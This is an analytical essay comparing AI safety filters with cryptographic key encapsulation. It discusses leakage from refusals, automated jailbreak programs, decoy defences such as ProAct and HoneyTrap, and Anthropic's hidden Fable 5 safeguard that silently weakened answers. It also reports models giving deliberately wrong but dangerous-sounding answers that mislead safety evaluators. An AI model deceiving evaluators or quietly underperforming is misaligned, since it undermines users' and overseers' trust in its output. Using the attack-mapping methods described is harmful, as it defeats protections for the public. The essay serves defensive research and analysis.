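This version is sound, and we can apply it to the refusal example. With about a million candidate boundaries (2^20) and an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error, the numerator is 18.8 bits. If the service refuses a tenth of the requests, the attacker needs at least 27 queries when refusals name a reason and 40 when they don't. If it refuses nine tenths, hiding the reason raises the minimum from 8 queries to 40. Real filters have far more possible boundaries, and real attackers don't use every bit. The calculation also assumes that every bit of the reason helps to locate the boundary, which biases the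 result in favour of hiding it.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) suggests treating leakage as a budget. It cautions that its leakage estimates are approximate and leave out signals such as response time. If a service reveals I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, an attacker learns at most N × I bits an hour, which is a convenient figure for comparing defences. In the example with a tenth of requests refused, removing the reason cuts I from 0.70 to 0.47 bits, or by about a third. A provider could cut the budget by the same amount by lowering its hourly query limit by a third, and honest users would still learn why it had refused them.

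### Refusals that change from run to run

The examples so far assume that a service treats the same request the same way every time. Language models often don't, because they pick each token partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Another AI model then sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

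Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got at least two different kinds of reply, partly because the temperature was varied. With the temperature fixed at zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts still got more than one kind, probably because of tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% did.

Classifying the replies added some variation. The average flip rate across the models fell from 25% to 18% when Larsen counted partial answers as full answers, and to 11% when he counted them as refusals. Two AI judges agreed on 89% of the replies they both labelled. Counting only the replies they agreed on lowered the flip rate from 27% to 18%, so most of the instability came from the models rather than the judging.

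The flips were concentrated where the rules are unclear: 89% of copyright requests were highly unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. This makes a boundary harder to map, because replies are least reliable close to it. But Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger models may be steadier. He also studied refusals by the model itself, not by a separate classifier. A classifier given the same prompt twice may well return the same verdict, although one that checks the model's answer will get different text on each run.

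Noise makes each reply from a decision oracle less informative. If the true verdict is equally likely to be yes or no, a reply that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. An error rate of 10% reduces one bit to 0.53, and an error rate of 25% reduces it to 0.19.

Repeating a prompt recovers much of the information that noise removes. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the majority of five replies is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies to a prompt only 92.4% of the time. He recommends that people who evaluate models take at least three samples per prompt, which raised the agreement to 95%.

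The closer two refusal rates are, the more queries an attacker needs to tell them apart. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers a coin that may have either of two known biases, both close to one half. The number of flips needed to identify the bias with 99% confidence grows in proportion to 1/(μ₁ − μ₂)², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two chances of heads. If heads stands for a refusal, halving the difference between two refusal rates quadruples the number of queries needed. An attacker who compares two very similar requests near a blurred boundary may therefore need a great many replies.

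Larsen found that refusals are more consistent at lower temperatures, which should make each accept-or-reject decision easier for an attacker to interpret. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin found that less random output leaked less information and took more queries to attack. These results are compatible because Larsen looked only at the decision, while Kaneko and Baldwin measured leakage through whole answers, whose wording can reveal more when it varies more.

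Adding noise to refusals would be a poor defence. The service would have to refuse some harmless requests at random or answer some harmful ones, and answering harmful ones would give the attacker what they wanted. An attacker could also reduce the effect of the noise by repeating requests, as long as the replies were right more often than wrong. Deliberately false feedback, such as a decoy answer, does not have to be right more often than wrong, so repetition might not help the attacker there.

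## Where the comparison with cryptography fails

A KEM's rejection key is false feedback that repeating the query does not expose. Whether an AI service could do something similar depends on how much the two systems have in common. In both, a stranger submits an input, a check accepts or rejects it, and the reply may reveal the result. Otherwise, they differ in almost every way that matters for hiding a refusal.

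| Point of comparison | KEM | AI safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Exact, public and the same for every sender | Learned from examples, and may differ between users |
| What acceptance gives the sender | A key they already have | An answer they didn't have |
| Honest inputs rejected | At most about 1 in 6 × 10^41, by NIST's estimate | 1 in 2,000 harmless queries to one Anthropic model |
| Basis for trusting it | A proof that rests on stated assumptions | Tests |
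| Effect of many accepted inputs | None that helps an attacker | Harmless answers can add up to a harmful one |
| Control over the sender | None assumed | The provider can identify, charge and exclude them |

### Who can predict the verdict

The re-encryption check applies an exact, public rule, so a sender can nearly always predict whether a ciphertext will pass. If a made-up ciphertext has a 2^−200 chance of being valid, Alice's verdict on it carries less than 2^−192 bits of information, and 2^64 such verdicts carry less than 2^−128 bits in total.

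An AI filter has no such rule. Anthropic has described how it revised the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules about what to allow, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally" trigger on the content they wanted to block. They had to check because the rules only guide the training. The classifier handles a new request according to what it learned from the examples, so even the people who wrote the rules can't be sure in advance what it will do.

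Better training would not remove all of the uncertainty, because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, whereas a ciphertext is valid or invalid whoever sends it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner, and the text may not show which.

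One remedy is to make the refusal rule depend on who is asking, as Anthropic does with its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. An attacker with an ordinary account then sees only the boundary that applies to ordinary accounts.

Many verdicts are still easy to predict, such as a refusal when someone openly asks for malware or an answer when someone asks for a soup recipe. But a person mapping a filter sends requests close to its boundary, where either outcome is plausible and a single verdict can reveal up to one bit of information. Hiding the verdict would therefore be much more useful to an AI provider than it is to the designers of ML-KEM.

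RSA with the old padding is a closer match, because Bleichenbacher's attacker also couldn't predict whether a ciphertext would be rejected. But that attacker didn't know the hidden message and so couldn't recognise a false one, whereas someone who asks an AI model for a working program has a good idea of what the program should do.

### What an accepted input is worth

Bob already has the shared key when he sends his ciphertext, so he gains nothing new if Alice accepts it. If she rejects a ciphertext and uses a substitute key, she withholds nothing that an honest sender needs from her.

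When an AI model accepts an attacker's request, it gives the attacker the answer they wanted. Anthropic describes the danger of its strongest models in terms of "uplift", meaning information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they couldn't have found elsewhere, for example through a search engine. By this definition, the attacker doesn't have the content until the model supplies it. They can then use it even if no field in the reply confirms that the filter let the request through.

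A provider can't hide an acceptance without withholding the answer. It can only try to disguise rejections as acceptances by giving false answers, which works while the attacker can't tell them from real ones. Unlike two random-looking keys, two answers to a technical question can differ in whether they are true, complete or usable. An attacker who tests a few answers learns something about which requests the filter rejects, as well as about the subject.

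### What happens to honest users

In September 2025, engineers working on TLS discussed a draft specification's warning that two honest parties using ML-KEM might, very rarely, derive different keys, in which case the client could try again. Eric Rescorla proposed deleting the passage. Quynh (2025), in *ML-KEM failures*, replied that implementers should treat ML-KEM as having no decryption failures, because the chance of one is "practically zero". If a connection does fail, the cause is almost certainly something else, and anyone who holds the private key could check by writing a separate program to compare the two ciphertexts.

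At a million exchanges a second, the least reliable version of ML-KEM would fail on average once in about 2 × 10^28 years. So when designers hide rejections, honest users practically never receive a substitute key unless a message was damaged or someone used the wrong key.

Because attackers can exploit decryption failures, Hofheinz and colleagues recommend that a KEM aiming for κ bits of security be built on encryption that fails with a probability of at most 2^−κ. For 128 bits, that is one failure in 3 × 10^38. The false positive rate that Anthropic measured on harmless queries, one in 2,000, is about 2^−11.

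The launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, measures something different, but no plausible adjustment would make the two systems' rates similar. Even after the August update, Anthropic expects some false positives will "inevitably" remain, and it still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design that could be used for good or ill.

False positives matter more when attackers are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. If its filter catches all 100 and also flags one in 2,000 harmless requests, it flags about 500 harmless requests a day. If the service disguised its refusals, five out of six disguised answers would go to honest people. A student or a technician could be given false instructions meant to waste an attacker's time, and would have less reason than an attacker to be suspicious.

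Safeguards can greatly change what an honest user gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder. The testers could separate the two groups because the fallbacks were visible. If the fallbacks had been silent, the testers would have blamed Fable 5 for the older model's mistakes.

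A visible refusal also has a drawback. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. But those users knew what had happened and could turn to another model. A user who received a disguised refusal would first have to notice that the answer was bad.

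### Simulating Alice without her key

Security proofs for KEMs rely on a simulator, a program that answers the attacker's ciphertexts in Alice's place without her private key. If the attacker can't distinguish the simulator's replies from Alice's, her replies give the attacker nothing useful, because the attacker could have run the simulator instead.

Barbosa and Hülsing, in *The security of Kyber's FO-transform*, gave a proof of this kind for the design that became ML-KEM. The attacker has to ask for every hash, so the simulator can choose the results. It keeps a secret random function R, which assigns a random-looking key to every possible ciphertext. For a KEM whose shared key is H(m), the simulator works as follows:

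1. When the attacker asks for the hash of a message m, the simulator encrypts m in the prescribed way and applies R to the ciphertext, so that H(m) = R(Enc(pk, m; G(m))).
2. When the attacker asks it to decapsulate a ciphertext c, the simulator returns R(c).

If the attacker follows the normal procedure, they pick m, compute c and H(m), and submit c. The simulator returns R(c), which equals H(m) because of how it chose the hash, so the attacker gets the key they expected. If they submit an altered ciphertext instead, they get a random-looking key that matches nothing they know, just as they would from Alice's implicit rejection. The simulator can do this without decrypting anything or checking which ciphertexts are valid.

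The proof replaces Alice with the simulator through a series of small changes to the security game, and nothing uses the private key from the seventh change onwards. The attacker might have a small chance of noticing some of these changes, and the final bound adds up those chances. For example, if two messages encrypted to the same ciphertext, the simulator would give both the same key. Decryption failures also need separate treatment, because the simulated decapsulation is what Hövelmanns and Majenz call "too good": it returns the right key even where Alice's software would make a mistake.

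The proof was precise enough to expose a weakness in Kyber's security guarantees. The version Barbosa and Hülsing studied used extra hashing steps, and possible collisions in one of those hashes made the bound too weak to justify the security levels claimed for the two larger parameter sets. They had not found an attack, but they recommended removing the extra steps, as Kyber's designers had already proposed.

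The same kind of simulator for an AI service would have to imitate the service's replies without having the dangerous knowledge that the filter protects. It could reproduce a uniform refusal, but when the filter let through a request for a working attack program, the simulator would have to supply a working program. Anyone who could write such a simulator would already have the knowledge, so the proof would show nothing. R can stand in for Alice because a key only needs to look random and agree with the hash. A useful answer also has to be correct, and nobody can write a correct answer without the knowledge it contains.

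A much weaker guarantee is possible for uniform refusals. If the charge is also the same for every refusal, anyone who knows that the service refused a request can reproduce the entire reply, so the reply reveals only the verdict. The corresponding guarantee for a decoy would be that no reader could tell it from a real answer. Whether that holds would depend on the reader's expertise and equipment, and cryptographers have no standard assumption from which to prove it.

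### Answers that add up

The simulator can respond to a million ciphertexts as easily as one, so the proof also covers attackers who combine many replies. The error terms grow with the number of queries, but they start so small that this rarely matters.

AI answers don't have this property. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., ICLR 2025) showed that someone can piece together dangerous knowledge from answers that are each acceptable, and that any defence which limits this also makes the model less useful. Disguising refusals would not help, because the filter has nothing to refuse. A provider would have to consider many requests together, which is difficult because students and researchers also ask long series of related questions.

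### What theory proves about filters

Cryptography has also produced results about the limits of AI filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that filters without access to an AI model's internal workings cannot make the model safe, but the paper's theorems prove a narrower claim.

The main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Ball and colleagues show how to build a model that accepts harmful instructions locked inside such puzzles. The model has enough computing time to solve them, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't tell these prompts from innocent ones. A filter could still stop them by refusing everything, so the theorem applies only to filters that let most innocent prompts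 through.

The other theorems change what the attacker and the filter can do:

| Type of filter | What Ball and colleagues construct | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A model that solves hidden puzzles | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt filter | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
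| Prompt filter | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists |
| Output filter | A model and a measure of harm | All efficient ones, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

Each row is a claim that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. Someone would have to build these models to behave this way, and Ball and colleagues accept that their behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to treat the theorems as a serious warning, but it doesn't show that any current AI model has the weakness.

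The theorem about output filters rules out a filter that works for every model and every conceivable kind of harm, but a filter for one well-understood kind of harm could still work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem and makes clear that its construction replaces both the model and the measure of harm. The new measure counts an answer as harmful because of something hidden in it that no efficient filter can detect. Ball and colleagues themselves note that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful answers are easy to recognise.

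None of these theorems depends on what a refusal reveals. The constructed prompts get past the filter on the first attempt, so it makes no difference whether refusals are visible, uniform or disguised. The theorems also don't cover filters that can inspect the model's internal state, and they don't establish how often a real filter will catch a real attacker.

### Advantages that only the provider has

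A KEM has to withstand an enormous number of queries from people its owner can't identify, and cryptographers often allow for 2^64 of them. At Fable 5.1's price of one cent for a charged refusal of 1,000 tokens, that many queries would cost about $180 quadrillion. A filter only needs to work until the provider notices the attacker, and the provider can examine the attacker's account, payments and earlier requests.

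An AI provider can also change its rule for all users at once, because it runs the filter on its own computers. Alice can replace her key pair, but the test for a valid ciphertext is part of a published standard that many manufacturers have built into their products. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The new classifier made anything an attacker had learned about that part of the old boundary much less useful.

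A quick change may create new mistakes. In June, Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats. A provider also cannot take back an answer it has already given. Attackers can get around account controls to some extent, as they did in the campaigns that used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download gives up all these advantages, because people can run it on their own machines and test it in private.

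Still, a KEM has to give safe replies to every query because it has no other defence against the sender. An AI provider with these controls can accept the risk of revealing individual verdicts, so it doesn't have to mislead honest users, who are most of its customers.

### What carries over

The cryptographic habit of disclosing no more than the user needs still applies. Honest users of an AI service need to know that it refused and roughly why. They rarely need the classifier's confidence score or threshold, which would help an attacker judge how close an attempt came to succeeding.

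The other habit is to expect hidden signals to leak. If Anthropic removed the marker that identifies a fallback, the model name, the usage record, the delay and the bill could still reveal it. Even if it disguised all of these, the fallback model might write differently or fail at tasks the original could do, and a regular user could notice.

Hövelmanns and Kudinov advised cautious KEM designers to choose a scheme that has a security proof even when its rejections are visible. An AI provider can't have such a proof, but it can test its filter against attackers who see every refusal, and release the model only if the filter performs well enough.

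## Decoy answers in place of refusals

Some researchers have nevertheless built AI systems that answer forbidden requests with decoys, mainly to mislead automated attacks. In many attacks on AI models, a program sends a request, a judge (usually another AI model) scores the reply, and the program revises the request based on the score. An open refusal gives the program accurate feedback. If the judge mistakes a decoy for a real answer, the program stops and reports a success, although it has obtained nothing useful.

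### How ProAct writes a decoy

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, describe a system called ProAct, which works in three steps:

1. One AI model decides whether the request is forbidden. In the original version, from October 2025, it reads the request and the earlier conversation, and it votes several times to reduce mistakes. The revision of February 2026 also includes a judge that reads the protected model's reply and decides whether it is a refusal. This step produces a short description of the topic as well.
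2. A second model writes a harmless reply that looks like a detailed answer. It works from the topic and doesn't see the original request, so it is less likely to answer the request by accident.
3. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful, specific and relevant. If it isn't convinced, it sends its reasons back to the second model, which tries again. ProAct sends the first convincing reply, or the last attempt if none succeeds.

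Requests that pass the first step get the protected model's normal answer. The five most common kinds of decoy in the researchers' data were all strings of emoji, binary digits or other code that supposedly contained the instructions.

The design assumes that the attacker's judge makes mistakes. For a reply r, let J(r) be 1 if the judge accepts it as harmful, and let G(r) be 1 if it really is harmful. ProAct looks for replies that maximise

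J(r) × (1 − G(r)).

This product is 1 only if the judge accepts a harmless reply. If the judge always agreed with G, the product would always be 0 and no decoy would work.

### Results against four attack programs

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four benchmarks, standard sets of requests that a model should refuse. They used four attack programs (PAIR, TAP, DAGR and X-Teaming) that revise their requests in response to feedback. The table gives the average attack success rate for each model over the 16 combinations of benchmark and program in the original version.

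| Target model | Attacks that succeeded without ProAct | With ProAct | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 87% | 28% | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 29% | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 29% | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71% | 25% | 46.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 55% | 17% | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 16% | 27.7 |

The results differed widely between the programs, which the averages don't show. With ProAct in place, PAIR and TAP succeeded at most 12% of the time in any combination, while DAGR and X-Teaming still succeeded 10% to 80% of the time. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna 13B on the AdvBench benchmark fell the most, from 94% to 2%. X-Teaming's rate against Qwen2.5 7B on AIR-Bench fell only from 97% to 80%, one of ProAct's weakest results.

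Part of the improvement comes from recognising more forbidden requests, which would help even if the system then refused openly. Zhao and colleagues tested this by using ProAct's first step as an ordinary filter for GPT-4.1 mini. Across the four benchmarks, DAGR and X-Teaming succeeded 89% of the time on average with no added defence, 61% with the filter and open refusals, and 47% with decoys. About two thirds of the fall therefore came from recognition and one third from the decoys. Decoys didn't always help, as X-Teaming succeeded 70% of the time against them on AdvBench, compared with 60% against open refusals.

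The evidence for decoys was much stronger in a larger test. On 3,817 AIR-Bench requests to GPT-OSS, the X-Teaming attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with no added defence, 86.6% with the intent check alone, and 29.7% with the full system.

Zhao and colleagues also followed 100 PAIR attacks on a filter that refused openly. The filter stopped 88 of them at the first attempt, but 80 had succeeded by the fourth and all 100 by the fifth. They take this as evidence that accurate refusals guide the attacker. However, they describe the sample as successful attacks, so the 100% success rate may only reflect how they chose the attacks. They also did not compare these attacks with ones that received no feedback.

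A filter that checked the model's answers did better than ProAct on the same GPT-4.1 mini tests, with an average attack success rate of 30%. Adding ProAct to the filter lowered the rate to 18%. But the filter generated about 2,000 extra tokens for each harmless request, while ProAct generated fewer than four. For forbidden requests, ProAct generated an average of 814 extra tokens.

### Who decided whether an attack had succeeded

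Zhao and colleagues based the success rates on the attack programs' own reports. A program that accepts a decoy would report a success, so the researchers had to separate real successes from false ones before calculating the rate. Their definition of the measure doesn't explain how they did this.

The judges were not independent either. By default, the attack programs, their judges and all three parts of ProAct used GPT-4.1 mini. ProAct's judge had no access to the attackers' instructions, but a decoy revised until it passed that judge had a good chance of passing the attackers' judges too, because they used the same model.

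Two further tests suggest that the method doesn't depend entirely on this overlap. Zhao and colleagues had two models score 100 decoys for compliance on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.80 with GPT-4.1 mini and 4.52 with the stronger GPT-5. They also used GPT-5 as the judge inside ProAct, where it accepted 89% of the decoys when the writer could use any style, but only 59% when the writer had to use ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code.

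These tests leave out the person running the program, who can read the replies it collects. On AIR-Bench, Zhao and colleagues attributed 89% of GPT-OSS's successful defences against X-Teaming to decoys that fooled the judge. If that share also held in the larger test, X-Teaming would have reported success on about 92% of requests, and roughly one in three of those reports would have been correct. Someone who could recognise a real answer would have to read about three replies to find one, which is extra work but wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

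### HoneyTrap

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI agents to deploy decoys in longer conversations. The first delays the attacker with vague replies, and the second writes answers that seem helpful but contain nothing usable. The third records and analyses the conversation, and the fourth coordinates the others.

The researchers wrote 100 hostile conversations of three to ten turns each and tried them on four models that are now old. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), from which they calculated two rates:

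- The attack success rate is the share of conversations with at least one reply scored 4 or 5.
- The mislead success rate is the share with at least one reply scored exactly 2.

They compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add safety instructions to the prompt. The table shows the best of those four for each model and measure.

| Model | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Attack success, best other defence | Misled, HoneyTrap | Misled, best other defence |
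|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.4% | 11.4% | 53% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% | 59% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 22.2% | 54% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.4% | 26.4% | 67% | 32% |

A conversation counts towards the mislead success rate if it contains at least one evasive reply, whether or not anyone would believe that reply, and the same conversation can also count as a successful attack. A third measure, the attacker's cost, is the average number of tokens used in a conversation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 39% to 62% higher than under the other defences. Long conversations also use more of the provider's computing power, because it has to generate the replies.

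Li and colleagues checked their results with a DeepSeek model and with human judges. HoneyTrap's attack success rate was 7% with DeepSeek and 6% with the human judges, while Self-Reminder, a defence that reminds the model to behave responsibly, had rates of 2% and 5%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that HoneyTrap had the lowest rate with every judge. HoneyTrap did keep a clear lead on misleading replies.

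They also report a test against "adaptive" attacks, in which success rates ranged from 2% to 17%. "Adaptive" here refers to single, carefully written requests, and doesn't mean that the attacker knew about the decoys or changed tactics in response to them.

To waste the attacker's time, HoneyTrap lengthens its delays as an attack progresses. An attacker who timed the replies might notice when the system flagged a possible attack and so recognize the decoy, much as Bleichenbacher's attacker could learn from a server's slow replies. A provider that wanted to hide this detection would have to delay ordinary answers too.

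### The filter has to recognise the request first

ProAct and HoneyTrap can give decoy answers only to requests they would otherwise have refused. If the first step classifies a dangerous request as harmless, the user gets a real answer. ML-KEM's re-encryption check almost never accepts an invalid ciphertext, so its designers could concentrate on what to return when a ciphertext fails the check.

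In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the harm when a filter misses a request. They train the model itself to prefer a useless answer to a usable one if an attack gets past its other defences. The model still learns to avoid both kinds of answer, so a decoy counts as a failure, though a less serious one.

On the open model Qwen3 8B, they combined this training with two existing defences. Human raters scored the usefulness of the answers attackers obtained from 0 to 4. The average fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with the other. Scores on standard tests of harmless tasks fell by at most about 1.5 points. But one defence became weaker on Llama 3 8B, where the average attack success rate rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. The training also didn't consistently help against attackers who optimised directly for usable content instead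 of a judge's approval.

Some models write decoys without being deliberately trained to do so. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong, and that more capable models do this better. It found no clear cause. This behaviour may frustrate attackers, but it also misleads people who evaluate a model's safety, since they may count a harmless decoy as a dangerous answer. *Strategic Dishonesty* also found that probes of a model's internal activity can detect the deception, though outside customers have no access to that activity.

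### How hard a decoy is to check

Simko and colleagues compared 1,000 decoys with 1,000 genuinely harmful answers. Their results show how much depends on what the judge looks for:

| Judge | Harmful answers | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard AI judges, range of shares flagged as harmful | 91.8% to 96.2% | 84.3% to 94.9% |
| AI judge told to look for usable content, share flagged as usable | 78.2% | 36.1% |
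| Human raters, average usefulness from 0 to 4 | 3.38 | 1.50 |
| Human raters, average for making sense from 0 to 4 | 3.65 | 1.48 |

The standard judges could barely tell the two sets apart. The judge in the second row did considerably better because it was told that some answers might be decoys and that it should reject them. An attacker could write similar instructions, although Simko and colleagues point out that a better judge is slower and more expensive to run.

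The human raters noticed that the decoys made little sense but still gave them an average of 1.50 for usefulness, and the stricter AI judge classed more than a third as usable. Some of those verdicts may be mistakes, but others may mean that the decoys contained something helpful. Simko and colleagues found signs that the most useless decoys were not the most effective for training, because a decoy has to stay fairly close to a real answer. A service that sent decoys to users would face the same problem, since a more convincing decoy may need to contain more of the truth.

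Programs are among the easiest answers to check, since running a decoy for a few minutes in a safe test environment will show that it does nothing. ProAct's encoded messages are easier still, since anyone who follows the decoding instructions gets gibberish. A short factual claim is also easy to check if a reliable source is available. Zhao and colleagues didn't test attackers who decoded ProAct's replies, knew about the decoys or read the answers themselves.

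A laboratory procedure is much harder to check. A novice may not know which step is wrong, and testing the procedure would take materials, equipment and possibly weeks of work. An expert might spot the error immediately. A decoy therefore works best on people who lack the knowledge to judge it, who are also the people a real answer would help most.

Searching for flaws in software falls between these cases, because guessing that a flaw exists is easier than confirming it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a defence that plants decoys in program code. Even after the researchers warned an attacking AI agent that the code might contain decoys, it confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning but searching code without decoys. It still spent about 30% of its output on the decoys. They worked despite the warning because each suspected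 decoy took effort to investigate. The warning also made the agent find fewer flaws in code that had no decoys, perhaps because it dismissed some real ones.

Decoys can be much easier to detect when you know what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI agent correctly identified decoy servers in 97% of cases when it had a list of clues and in 19% when it didn't. If a widely used AI service relied on decoys, attackers would have a strong reason to compile and share such a list.

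### Keeping decoys consistent

An attacker can also test a decoy by asking the same question again. If two answers give different temperatures for the same step, at least one is false. ML-KEM avoids the equivalent problem by using a fixed seed, so a repeated ciphertext always produces the same substitute key. An AI service could similarly store its decoys and return the same one whenever it received an identical request.

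That wouldn't help if the attacker changed the wording. In a KEM, different ciphertexts should produce unrelated keys, so substitute keys don't have to agree with each other. But rewordings of the same technical question should get consistent answers, and the answer to a follow-up question should fit the earlier ones. The service would have to store the false facts it had invented and build on them.

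HoneyTrap does some of this by keeping a record of its earlier deceptions within a conversation. *Say Shibboleth* mentions AgentTrap, a decoy system for AI agents whose false responses also build on one another. But an attacker can open a second account, where the service may have no record of its earlier false answers, or ask another company's model. To stay consistent with one another, companies would have to agree on the same falsehoods, as OpenSSL and NSS had to use the same substitute messages.

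Real answers also contain mistakes and vary from run to run, so one contradiction doesn't prove that the service is sending decoys. An attacker would need to find more contradictions than the model normally produces. On easy questions, where a good model is usually consistent, even a few contradictions would suggest decoys.

### Honest users who receive a decoy

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that decoys would confuse ordinary users, and they rely on the first step to prevent this. The model reconsiders the request unless one verdict leads by at least two votes. They also used the IFEval benchmark to test whether ProAct made models worse at following instructions. Scores fell by at most two percentage points in the original version and didn't change in the revision.

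IFEval tests whether a model obeys requirements such as a word limit or a format. It doesn't test how a model treats toxicologists or security engineers whose work resembles an attack, who are the honest users most likely to receive a decoy. Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 harmless conversations, mostly from general benchmarks of tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. Average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 to 8.39. They conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it.

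Their own examples show how close harmless and forbidden requests can be. They treat a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless, but a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin as an attack. A journalist looking into a real allegation could easily make a request close to the boundary between the two.

In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) propose a milder system that gives a safe, general answer and adds a question meant to draw out what the user wants. An honest user would at least get some accurate information. The design is preliminary, and the test set contained no harmless requests, so the experiment could not measure how often the system would treat honest users as suspects.

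None of these safeguards lets an honest user recognise that they were given a decoy by mistake. A programmer who receives a broken program will probably notice when it fails, but may blame the model's ability. A student who receives a false safety limit for a chemical may have no practical way to check it and could act on it. False positives could therefore do the most harm where decoys are hardest to detect.

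## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard and its withdrawal

In June 2026 Anthropic tried silent degradation on Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, and dropped the practice within days. The model launched on 9 June with visible safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. A fourth safeguard worked without notifying the user, and the launch announcement didn't mention it.

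### What section 1.5 described

The fourth safeguard appeared only in section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document. Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reproduces the original. The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for the first large stage of a model's training, systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of those chips.

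When the safeguard was active, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding instructions that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

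Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from the intended loss of effectiveness.

Some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrongly described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The original section states that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. A rerouted user gets the best answer a weaker model can give, whereas Anthropic meant to hold back the stronger model itself. Anthropic listed distillation among the visible safeguards, so the hidden safeguard was not aimed at distillation, although people sometimes assume it was.

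Anthropic said it added the safeguard because Fable 5 might speed up other companies' work on powerful AI systems, and those companies might not have comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it wanted a technical barrier against "the actors most willing to violate these terms". After the controversy began, a spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protected an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

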